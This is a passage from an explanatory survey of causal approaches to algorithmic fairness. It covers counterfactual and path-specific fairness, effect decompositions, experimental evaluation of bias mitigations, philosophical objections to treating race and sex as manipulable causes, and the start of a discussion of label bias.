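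Parity and counterfactual fairness coincide under strong assumptions. If X is exactly A plus one normally distributed error that would stay the same in any group, and the analyst uses a linear predictor, then removing the association with A leaves only the error. Silva is right that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance. But someone who is free to invent the model can always satisfy counterfactual fairness, as Rosenblatt and Witter correctly argue, and they state that this is the setting they consider. A developer's claim of counterfactual fairness therefore depends on how well the developer can justify the causal model.

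### Path-specific effects

Counterfactual fairness blocks every route from the attribute to the decision, including routes that many people would accept. Path-specific fairness blocks only some of them. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, credit the idea to Nabi and Shpitser and to Chiappa, among others, and illustrate it with college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared students are. Preparation raises test scores, but opportunities also raise them directly, for example through access to coaching. A college may accept the route through preparation and reject this one:

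race → opportunities → test score → admission

To compute the effect along this route, the analyst changes race on the route and nowhere else. Suppose good opportunities add 10 points to preparation and another 5 points directly to the test score, and that the score otherwise equals preparation. An applicant without those opportunities has a preparation of 60 and a score of 60. If race changed along every route and brought good opportunities with it, preparation would rise to 70 and the score to 75. If race changed only along the coaching route, preparation would stay at 60 and the score would rise to 65. The admission rule is path-specifically fair if applicants like this one would be admitted at the same rate with the altered score as with the real one.

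### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues think colleges should not use these definitions as rules. They simulated 100,000 applicants, in which one racial group had fewer educational opportunities, and looked for the best admissions policy that each definition allowed. For every definition, another policy that admitted the same number of applicants produced more graduates and more diversity. Under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness for the coaching route, the best permitted policy was to admit applicants by lottery.

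The argument for the lottery starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission, p. Fairness requires p to equal the average chance over all the scores these applicants might have had in the other group. If any score was possible there, the average can equal this maximum only if every score in that group also has a chance of p. The same reasoning then applies to everyone else, so all applicants have the same chance. If the admissions committee also knew each applicant's age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

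Their more general theorem covers path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case, and two other causal definitions. One of these, counterfactual equalised odds, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The theorem says that any policy satisfying one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every stakeholder would prefer some alternative within the same budget. It needs several conditions:

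- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how much weight to give diversity.
- Each group contains some applicants worth admitting, and the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that no sizeable block of applicants is tied.
- For path-specific fairness, applicants' values in the actual and counterfactual worlds must also vary jointly, without a fixed formula linking them. The characteristics on which the fairness condition depends must take a finite number of values, at least two of which occur in every group.

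Even then, the result holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants, so there can be exceptions, though a randomly drawn distribution would have no chance of being one. The theorem does not cover a fourth definition, counterfactual predictive parity, which requires rejected applicants of each race to have had equal chances of graduating if admitted. But this definition also leads to dominated policies in some common cases, including one in which the group that the college wants to admit more of has lower average graduation rates.

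The lottery result has an exception when changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same constant. The college can then set thresholds that differ by that constant and still select on merit. Kusner and colleagues' additive model of the law-school data makes an assumption of this kind, which is why it could rank students. Nilforoshan and colleagues reply that race probably affects test scores in more complicated ways. They are surely right, so anyone who uses the exception is relying on an unrealistic model.

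Silva defends counterfactual fairness differently, without naming its critics. Counterfactual fairness filters the information that goes into a prediction, and an institution can still pursue other goals when it turns predictions into decisions, such as by reserving places for a group. Silva writes that anyone who expects the filter alone to produce an optimal allocation has "seriously misunderstood it". This answers people who would use the definition as an admissions policy, but does not refute the theorem, which concerns decisions.

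The theorem also assumes that stakeholders care only about who gets in. Someone who objects in principle to a college treating applicants differently by race might reasonably prefer a dominated policy. Most of the undominated policies set different thresholds for different races, which an American college would find very hard to defend after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race-conscious admissions.

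Returning to parity metrics would not avoid the problem, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) adds that parity metrics and causal definitions can both allow policies that seem plainly unfair.

### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

The domination results concern policies that force an effect to zero. An analyst can also measure the effects and leave the policy to others, and Plečko and Bareinboim's decomposition is meant for this. It sorts variables into mediators W and confounders Z, such as age, and assumes no hidden confounders.

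Let D(a₁, W(a₀)) be the decision a person would receive if the attribute were a₁ but the mediators had the values they would have had under a₀. In terms of decisions, the definitions are

NDE = P(D(a₁, W(a₀)) = 1) − P(D(a₀) = 1)

NIE = P(D(a₁, W(a₀)) = 1) − P(D(a₁) = 1)

SE(a) = P(D(a) = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = a)

and the selection-rate gap between a₁ and a₀ is

gap = NDE − NIE + SE(a₀) − SE(a₁).

NDE is the natural direct effect, and NIE is the natural indirect effect. The NIE term has a minus sign because it measures the change from a₁ back to a₀. The SE terms are spurious effects, which come from confounders.

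At the two-job firm, let a₁ be group A, a₀ be group B and W be the job. Nothing confounds the comparison, so both spurious terms are zero. The only new quantity is the selection rate if people were treated as members of group A but made group B's job choices. It is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% before the mitigation and 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 20% = 25% after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 52% | 40% |
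| Selection rate, group B | 28% | 40% |
| Group A's treatment, group B's job choices | 28% | 25% |
| NDE, in points | 0 | −15 |
| NIE, in points | −24 | −15 |
| Gap (NDE − NIE), in points | +24 | 0 |

The mitigation created a direct effect of 15 points in favour of group B, which offsets an indirect effect of 15 points in favour of group A. The indirect effect fell from 24 points because group A's chances in the two jobs now differ by 25 points, down from 40. If the effect through job choice is unfair, the firm has reduced it but not removed it.

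The figure of 15 points depends on the baseline. If the calculation uses group A's job choices instead of group B's, applicants treated as members of group B would have a selection rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, compared with group A's 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Averaged over all 200 applicants, the effect is 22.5 points, which is what a name-swap test would find. All three numbers are correct, so a developer could make the same mitigation look twice as discriminatory by reporting 30 points instead of 15.

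A direct effect can also average out to zero while discrimination continues. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a startup where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely to be hired than older women. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the natural direct effect is zero. Estimating the effect separately for narrower groups solves this but requires more data.

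*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) examines the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records in which women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. It attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of sex, meaning any effect that does not pass through the listed mediators. An effect through an unrecorded mediator would therefore count as direct.

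Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that training a model to have no parity gap is almost never enough to make its causal effects fair. Controlling the effects on a score may not be enough either, because turning the score into a yes-or-no decision can undo fairness guarantees, as *Mind the Gap* (2024) points out.

### What it costs to remove each route

An employer who pleads business necessity claims that some causal path from the protected attribute to the decision is too useful to give up. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) offers a way to check this by measuring how much accuracy a model loses when each path is removed.

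They train a separate predictor for every combination of direct, indirect and spurious effects that one might remove. Each predictor must bring the removed effects to zero and keep the others as strong as they are in the recorded outcomes. The cost of removing another effect is the increase in prediction error from one predictor to the next:

excess loss = loss after removal − loss before removal.

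The excess loss from removing an effect depends on which effects have already been removed, and three effects can be removed in six orders. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the excess loss over all six, which gives the Shapley value used in game theory. They average the change in the selection-rate gap in the same way, then divide it by the average excess loss to see how much the gap narrows per unit of lost accuracy.

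They tried this on the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, and the confounders are age and sex. Accuracy is measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Removing the indirect effect of race lowers AUROC by about 12% and narrows the gap between White and non-White defendants by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect lowers AUROC by about 6% and narrows the gap by 3 points, a slightly larger reduction in the gap for each percent of AUROC lost. Removing the direct effect barely lowers AUROC because that effect contributes little to the predictions.

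In the paper's scenario, a team of analysts removes the direct and spurious effects and keeps the indirect one. This choice is less demanding, but it treats criminal records as a legitimate path from race to risk. If police arrest non-White people more readily for the same conduct, keeping the indirect effect preserves some of the discrimination the team set out to remove.

The same problem affects the measured loss of accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, but they measure accuracy against recorded reoffending. A model that stops reproducing biased policing will appear less accurate on records that biased policing helped to create, so part of the 12% may not be a real loss of accuracy.

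## The case for experimenting on the intervention itself

Economists and outside auditors often evaluate a mitigation as they would a job-training scheme. The mitigation is the treatment, and the outcome is what happens to people, such as whether they get a loan or end up in hospital. This approach doesn't require prior agreement on which causal paths from race to a decision are fair.

*A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* argues that any evaluation of fairness must include a counterfactual analysis of effects on people's well-being. According to *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), Kasy and Abebe similarly propose studying an algorithm's causal impact on inequality. They warn that a system can be fair to people whom the decision-maker considers equally deserving and still reinforce existing inequality.

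### The change in a gap

Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the mitigation and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it. The gap between groups a and b is

G₁ = E[Y(1) | A = a] − E[Y(1) | A = b] with the mitigation, and

G₀ = E[Y(0) | A = a] − E[Y(0) | A = b] without it.

The experiment tries to estimate G₁ − G₀. Rearranging the terms gives

G₁ − G₀ = θ_a − θ_b, where θ_a = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = a], and likewise for b.

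The change in the gap is the difference between the mitigation's effects on the two groups. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps*, point out that each of these effects is an ordinary treatment effect. To estimate them, researchers have to vary the mitigation but need only record people's race.

Their example is Medicare, the public health insurance for which most Americans qualify at 65. Using survey data, they estimated that the share of people who could not afford to see a doctor fell at that age by 7.0 percentage points among Hispanic respondents and 3.0 among White respondents. This shrank the 17.9-point gap between the two groups by 4.0 points.

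Both effects need reporting. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, and considers three mitigations.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap, in points | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 60% | 40% | 20 | | |
| Mitigation 1 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Mitigation 2 | 50% | 40% | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mitigation 3 | 45% | 35% | 10 | −15 | −5 |

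All three mitigations halve the gap in approval rates, but only mitigation 1 gets loans for people who would otherwise have been refused. Mitigation 2 only levels down, lowering approvals in the favoured group without raising them in the other. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta's settlement over housing ads also permits levelling down. Someone who measured only the gap would see no benefit from a mitigation that raised approvals by 10 points in both groups.

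### Without the intervention, who decides?

G₀ depends on what would be used in place of the system under evaluation. Cowgill and Tucker argue that an algorithm should be compared with the decisions it replaces, because its internal weights can be misleading. They describe a résumé-screening algorithm that marked candidates down for attending non-elite colleges. Graduates of those colleges still gained disproportionately from its introduction, because the human screeners had marked them down even more. Conversely, a lending model that favours a minority will reduce lending to that minority if the previous loan officers favoured the group more.

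They make the same complaint about the coverage of Amazon's experimental hiring tool. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, but did not compare it with Amazon's recruiters, whose past decisions had supplied the training data. Amazon dropped the tool and reportedly went back to human screeners, who may have been worse.

A firm can make this comparison fairly cheaply. The two methods will give the same result for many candidates, so the firm only needs to experiment with the others.

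Critics worry that a human benchmark encourages engineers to stop as soon as they beat a biased recruiter. Cowgill and Tucker reply that most of the cost lies in building the first version, so further improvements are cheap. They predict that firms will therefore keep improving their tools, but firms may not. The comparison with recruiters also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its mitigation. If a hiring tool favours men less than the recruiters it replaces did, but would have favoured them just as little without its mitigation, the mitigation achieved nothing. To detect this, a trial needs a third arm that uses the unmitigated tool.

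### Randomising the people affected

A trial in a Colorado county shows how hard it is to measure a change in a gap between groups. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. The tool was not itself a fairness intervention, but some states had held back similar tools for fear of embedded bias.

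The trial covered 4,681 children. Access to the score reduced an index of harm, built from hospital records, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Harm fell more among Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than among others, and the estimated gaps shrank by 50–80%, but none of those reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper had reported a highly significant joint result, which came from a problem with a statistical software command.

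The estimate is imprecise mostly because the errors in θ_a and θ_b both add to the error in the difference between them. With two groups of equal size and equally variable outcomes, the standard error of the change in the gap is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a change of the same size takes four times as many people. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, so the standard error of the change in the racial gap is more than five times that of the overall effect.

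The trial's most striking racial result has the same weakness, since some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children. Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similarly low risk, but with it the two rates were comparable.

Randomising individuals also assumes that treating one person does not affect another, which is often false when places are limited. Suppose 200 equally qualified people compete for 100 places, and half of them get help with their applications. If the help moves 10 places to the people who got it, 60% of them succeed, against 40% of the rest, and the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. If everyone gets the help, there are still 100 places for 200 people, so the overall success rate does not change.

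*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in New York City, where students apply to over 900 high school programmes through a central match. The researchers sent students lists of nearby, high-performing programmes that were likely to admit them, focusing on middle schools that had sent few students to such programmes. In simulations, recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student caused acceptance rates to fall sharply, even for students the city had told had at least a 99% chance of admission. Students with the fewest good options nearby suffered most. The researchers therefore capped the number of recommendations for each programme.

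In the trial, 5.6% of the 444 treated applicants matched to a programme the team had recommended to them. Of the 822 control applicants, 3.3% matched to one the team would have recommended (p = 0.071). No programme rejected a treated applicant it had been recommended to. These results are encouraging, but they show the effect on only one side of the gap. Measuring the change in the gap would also require knowing who would otherwise have had those places.

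One remedy is to randomise at two levels. Researchers randomly assign whole labour markets or school districts a low or high share of people to treat, then randomly choose who is treated within each. If the benefit shrinks as the share rises, competition is probably the reason.

### Randomising the people who decide

Cases can also affect each other through the staff who handle them. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw risk scores for even-numbered cases only. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge who sees scores half the time may pay less attention to them than one who always sees them.

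In a simple version of their model, a judge who disagrees with a score follows it with probability b + a·s, where s is the share of past cases that came with a score. Let ρ be the average difference between the recommended decisions and the judge's own. The measured effect of showing scores is then

(b + a·s) × ρ.

If b = 0.2, a = 0.6 and ρ = 10 percentage points, a trial that shows scores in half the cases finds an effect of 5 points, but showing them in every case would have an effect of 8 points. The trial would instead overstate the effect of full adoption if judges have a limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings, because they would respond less as warnings become more common.

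Raji and Liu applied their model to the Dane County data with simulated judges. Changing how they assigned scores to judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-White women, but barely changed it for White men. A trial's design could therefore make a gap appear to change, or hide a real change. The simulation cannot show that the real judge behaved this way. The original researchers found no significant spillover between cases, but Raji and Liu reply that the original test could not detect this kind of spillover because it only reordered the cases and left the share with scores the same.

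The alternative is to randomise judges, so that some always see scores and others never do. This removes mixed exposure but needs many judges. With only one judge in each arm, any difference in outcomes could come from the judges rather than the scores. The same applies to randomising offices or courts.

In Colorado, the same teams handled families with and without scores. If the social workers applied what they learned from the scores to families without scores, the trial understated the benefit. Grimon and Mills found similar effects in each of the first three quarters of their sample, which suggests little learning, though the estimates were imprecise.

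### Running both versions on the same case

Running software with and without a mitigation on the same cases, as the bank did earlier, measures only the effect on the software's output. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers can compute both outputs and randomise which one the decision-maker sees.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in selective college admissions. Two models gave somewhat different scores, and reviewers saw one of the two, chosen at random. Seeing the more favourable score had a small effect on admission that was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every demographic group. If one model had been a mitigated version of the other, a paired run would have shown a difference in scores that had no detectable effect on admission.

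### When nobody can randomise

An agency may introduce a mitigation in some offices before others. Suppose the gap falls from 12 points to 8 in an office that adopts it, and from 12 to 10 over the same period in an office that has not adopted it yet. The estimated effect is a reduction of 2 points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first office alone would give 4. The estimate is right only if the gap in the first office would also have fallen to 10 without the mitigation. That assumption is doubtful if the office adopted early because it was already trying to reduce bias.

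Early results can also fade. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. A study that Cowgill and Tucker cite found that release rates changed slightly at first, but the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. An evaluation that ended after a few months would have missed this.

Natural experiments use a rule or event that changes who gets an intervention for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. Medicare's age limit is a good example because people just under 65 are much like people just over 65. The main threat is that something else changes at the same point, such as many people retiring around 65, which could affect their access to a doctor. The result also applies only to people near that age.

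People may also respond strategically to an intervention. "Ban the box" policies forbid employers to use criminal histories in hiring decisions. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, employers responded by relying more on characteristics correlated with criminal history, including race. The experiment detected this because it measured what happened to applicants. An auditor who checked only that employers had stopped using criminal records would have judged the policy a success.

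### Choosing interventions by their effect on privilege

The designs above evaluate an intervention that someone has already chosen. *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, by the four researchers who defined counterfactual fairness, proposes a way to choose one. In its setup, an agency with a budget for a limited number of interventions seeks the largest total benefit, but rejects any plan under which someone's expected outcome exceeds, by more than a set margin, what it would have been had that person belonged to another group. The paper calls this excess "counterfactual privilege".

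Suppose a housing subsidy raises any recipient's income by $100,000 over ten years, and majority recipients gain another $50,000 because of discrimination. An agency with one subsidy maximises total income by giving it to someone in the majority. With a margin of $40,000, it must choose someone in the minority instead.

The researchers tried this with data on 345 New York high schools and a hypothetical budget for 25 of them to each hire a calculus teacher, aiming to raise the share of students who take college entrance exams. In their model, students could also benefit from classes at nearby schools, which is one kind of interference between cases. All 25 teachers went to majority-White schools when there was no privilege limit, and to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools when the limit was tight.

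No one hired the teachers, so this plan is based on a model and has not been tested. The method assumes the causal model is already known. Unlike the comparison of gaps, it also requires an estimate of how each outcome would change if race changed. It can't help when the available interventions benefit everyone equally, because no way of distributing them would reduce anyone's privilege.

### A smaller gap does not show what caused it

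Medicare narrowed the gap in access to doctors, but this does not show that ethnicity caused the original 17.9-point gap. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that even if differences in where people live fully explained why Medicare helped one group more, those differences might not have caused the gap. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) works within this limit. It divides a health gap into the part a hypothetical intervention would remove and the part that would remain, and does not try to estimate the effect of race or gender.

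Showing that an intervention narrows a gap is enough for a health department that wants to reduce the gap, but not for a developer who claims to have removed discrimination. Suppose the two-job firm had randomised its mitigation across many identical hiring rounds. It would have found that the mitigation lowered group A's selection rate by 12 points and raised group B's by 12, closing the 24-point gap. Even a flawless experiment could miss the direct effect that the mitigation had introduced, unless the firm also ran a name-swap test in both arms.

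## The objection that race and sex are not causes that can be varied alone

A name-swap test changes only a name, but developers who say they have neutralised race or sex usually mean that the same applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that this comparison makes sense. If they are right, the effect of race or sex has no defined value, so nobody can show that it lies within a margin of zero.

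### No causation without manipulation

In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland argued that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. An employer could randomly assign applicants to a training course, so the course could be a cause of getting hired, but nobody could randomly assign them a race. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) accepts that researchers cannot manipulate race directly. Researchers must therefore explain how an experiment on something else, such as names, supports a claim about racial discrimination.

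In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) called it a mistake to read the "race effects" in regression analyses as causal. But he thought race still mattered in causal studies, because an intervention can affect racial groups differently. A mitigation trial measures this difference when it estimates the change in a gap, θ_a − θ_b. Holland's objection therefore applies to claims about the attribute effect but not to claims about the intervention effect.

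One reply is that researchers can estimate the effects of smoking even though they can't make people smoke. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, take this example from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. The example doesn't fully answer Holland, because only ethics and law rule out a smoking experiment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl goes further, arguing that a causal model can define the effect of setting a variable even if nobody knows how to set it. That works only if the variable would mean the same thing after the change.

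### Features that make up a category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex cannot be varied alone. Their first example is a diagram that shows being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass on Sundays. An analyst who wants the direct effect of being Catholic would hold churchgoing fixed. Many Catholics skip Mass, but if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. Mass is part of what makes up Catholicism, as hydrogen is part of what makes up water. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive rather than causal.

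They say the same about sex in the Berkeley admissions. Splitting the effect of sex into direct and indirect parts requires modularity, the assumption that one can change one arrow in the diagram without changing the others. But in a society that sees mathematics as male, that association is part of what sex means. If men and women applied to mathematics at equal rates, sex would mean something different, and the arrow from sex to admission might change too.

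They argue for this view of sex with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind. The rejections would become the kind of discrimination that worries people if society also steered everyone with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The direct effect is therefore objectionable because of the patterns that analysts set aside as indirect effects.

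This explains well why the law protects sex and not earlobes, but it does not show that every experiment on a protected attribute is meaningless. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that a researcher could easily describe a candidate as a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and record what the decision-maker does. The difficulty is calling the result the effect of being Catholic.

A related difficulty is finding the right person for the comparison. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) discusses Hu's example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His White counterpart, Greg, might have the same grades at the same school. But if Jamal faced obstacles that Greg would not have faced, Greg should have higher grades. An employer could treat Jamal the same as a Greg with equal grades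 and still prefer a Greg with higher grades.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Whether it is true depends on which non-Latina Nora one considers most similar to the real one, and on what race is. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If social relations make up race, an analyst can't change it without also changing those relations. Kasirzadeh and Smart suspect that counterfactual fairness relies on a third view, that race is a biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated. They want analysts who use counterfactuals to state which theory of race they have adopted and why, and what they count as similar, but they don't call for a ban on counterfactuals.

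### What the objection does to a claim of neutralisation

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) shows that whether sex counts as the cause of a decision can depend on what one holds fixed. The US Supreme Court's majority compared a gay man who had been fired with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that he had lost his job because of his sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

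Suppose a hiring system rejects all gay applicants. A gay man's sex explains his rejection entirely under the majority's comparison and not at all under the dissenters'. A vendor that held sexual orientation fixed would find no effect of sex and could claim to have neutralised it. The calculation would be correct, but the vendor would have assumed the dissenters' answer to the question that divided the Court.

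Mossé and colleagues describe a case in which a man and a woman with similar résumés both attend job interviews in skirts and make-up. The researcher has held everything but gender fixed. But norms about clothes are arguably part of gender, so the employer's reaction to a man in a skirt is weak evidence of how the employer treats men and women who dress as most people do.

### Replacing the attribute with its perception

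In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. In a hiring study, the recruiter then receives the treatment, and a researcher can assign it at random by changing the name on an application. The researcher doesn't have to imagine the applicant with a different childhood, because his upbringing and schooling came before the recruiter saw the application. The approach also suits discrimination lawsuits, which usually concern what one employer did.

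Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving someone's race changes how people interpret everything else about them. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black. Likewise, a prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest will find a record with no previous arrests more remarkable when the defendant is Black. Two defendants with identical records would then have the same number of arrests but differ in how remarkable that number seems to the prosecutor.

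In a 2022 study, Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and White people at similar rates when their case files were similar, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this shows an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat people with the same record alike. Someone who thinks prosecutors should make allowances for discriminatory policing might expect them to charge Black defendants less often than White defendants with the same record, and so could consider equal rates unfair.

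Kasirzadeh and Smart also reject the appeal to perception, because people who disagree about what race is will disagree about what perceiving it means. This objection seems too strong, since a researcher can measure how a name affects callbacks without knowing everything the recruiter inferred from it. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that calling the result discrimination requires a further judgement about how the recruiter ought to have responded. They dispute the idea that good statistical method is enough to establish the conclusions of many audit studies, not the conclusions themselves.

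### Race as a bundle of elements

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can change. A name is one stick, and a neighbourhood or a school might be others. Kohler-Hausmann also worried that moving one stick could alter the bundle. If researchers sent employers in one city enough résumés from men called Jamal, those employers might change their beliefs about who has that name. Mossé and colleagues answer that researchers can safely ignore this effect in a small experiment, though it may matter for a sweeping change of policy.

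Mossé and colleagues propose a condition, which they call causal consistency, for treating such a bundle as a cause. If a bird pecks at anything red, "red" is a good summary of the cause because crimson, scarlet and every other shade of red have the same effect. Similarly, race can be a cause if changing each of its elements has roughly the same effect on the decision. In a relaxed version of the condition, the average effect of the elements must be very close to almost all of their separate effects.

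Suppose a résumé screener selects applicants with distinctively Black names 0.5 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively White names. It also selects members of a Black students' society 4.5 points less often than identical applicants from another society. If the two effects are weighted equally, their average is 2.5 points, which exceeds a two-point margin. If names get 80% of the weight, the average is 1.3 points and the vendor can claim neutralisation. Neither effect is close to the average, so the screener fails even the relaxed test, and the vendor should report the two effects separately. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race would pass such a test across many settings.

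### Changing something else instead

In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson offered another way to interpret an estimated effect of race. *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) says that, under their interpretation, the estimate is the effect of intervening on related variables that people could change, given certain assumptions about those variables.

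In the two-job firm, the variable could be job choice, which can change without anyone changing groups. The direct effect of 30 points calculated earlier is then a prediction that group B would be 30 points ahead if its members sought the two jobs in the same proportions as group A and the firm kept its selection rates from after the mitigation.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rightly object that knowing how women would fare if they applied to mathematics as often as men is not enough to show whether a university discriminates now. The approach is better suited to predicting the effects of a policy such as a recruitment drive.

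### When the hypothetical change happens

Rahmattalabi and Xiang build on the perception approach. They require an evaluator to state both when the hypothetical change happens and what changes the perception, since swapping postcodes might give a different result from swapping names. Their simulated hiring process shows how much the timing matters.

The simulation has 100,000 applicants, about three-quarters of them men. Qualifications, X, follow a normal distribution with a mean of α for men and −α for women. Each applicant gets a good interview score (S = 1) or a poor one (S = 0), and then the firm decides whether to hire (D = 1):

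P(S = 1) = σ(2X ± β)

P(D = 1) = σ(2X + S ± γ)

The sign is plus for men and minus for women, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. So β is the bias in the interview, and γ is the bias in the final decision. With γ = 0.2, an applicant with X = 0 has these chances of being hired:

| | Man | Woman | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a good interview score | 76.9% | 69.0% | 7.9 |
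| After a poor interview score | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 |
| Before the interview, β = 0 | 65.9% | 57.0% | 8.9 |
| Before the interview, β = 0.25 | 67.3% | 55.5% | 11.8 |
| Before the interview, β = 0.5 | 68.6% | 54.1% | 14.5 |

The top two rows are the same for every value of β, so an evaluator who starts after the interview misses the interviewer's bias. In the full simulation, the effect measured after the interview also stayed almost flat as β rose, while the effect measured before the interview kept growing.

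The raw selection-rate gap matched the pre-interview effect only when men and women were equally qualified. The gap understated discrimination against women when women were better qualified and overstated it when men were.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang also tested mitigations, with equal qualifications and β = 0.25. Gender had an effect of 10.5 points on hiring in the original data. Reweighting the training data reduced the effect to 7–8 points. Their own method replaces the affected scores and decisions with estimates of what they would have been without the bias. Correcting only the final decision this way reduced the effect to 8.4 points. Correcting the interview as well eliminated it, but they designed the method to produce that result.

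One of their comparisons is hard to believe. A method that favours the disadvantaged group in borderline cases left a selection-rate gap of 2.8 points but an effect of about 14 points. The simulation assigned gender at random and qualifications were equal, so the gap and the effect should match for any fixed hiring rule. Unless the two tests applied the method differently, at least one figure is wrong. The point about timing doesn't depend on this comparison.

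Records of police stops in New Orleans showed a similar pattern. The estimated effect of perceived race on arrest was 8.2 points against Black drivers when measured from the decision to search, and 3.9 points when measured from the decision to arrest. Unlike the simulation results, these estimates depend on the assumption that the records contain every important confounder.

### What an evaluator can claim

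Suppose a vendor swaps names on a set of applications and the selection rate changes by less than the margin for a negligible effect. The vendor can conclude that those names, as signals of race, have a negligible effect on those applications at the screening stage, but not that being Black makes no difference to an applicant's chances. The test held the rest of each application fixed, and a Black applicant may also list a Black students' society or have an interview score that already reflects bias.

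To make a claim about race as a bundle, a vendor has to vary those other elements too and defend its choice of elements and weights. It could instead estimate how much of the gap would remain if both groups sought the same jobs. An employer could use that figure to plan recruitment, but would still need a separate argument about whether the screener discriminates.

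## Whether recorded outcomes can be used to check an intervention

Comparing error rates seems to avoid the dispute over what it means to change someone's race. An auditor can measure how often a system is wrong about each group using only its predictions and a record of the right answers. The bank described earlier could run both versions of its software on old applications and see which one's errors are spread more evenly across groups.

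Recorded outcomes may be wrong or incomplete. A hiring model usually learns from recruiters' past decisions, so if a recruiter discriminated, some of those recorded decisions are wrong. Researchers call this label bias (a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict). In lending and bail, the records may be accurate but selective, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court never learns whether the defendants it jailed would have come back for trial.

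Label bias and selective outcomes can both distort equalised odds, calibration and plain accuracy, but not selection rates.

### Hiring records with a known amount of discrimination

Label bias is hard to study because ordinary records don't show how much discrimination affected the outcomes. If employers called back fewer older applicants, the reason may be that those applicants were less qualified. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training hiring models on the results of an audit study, in which the researchers had chosen the applicants' ages.

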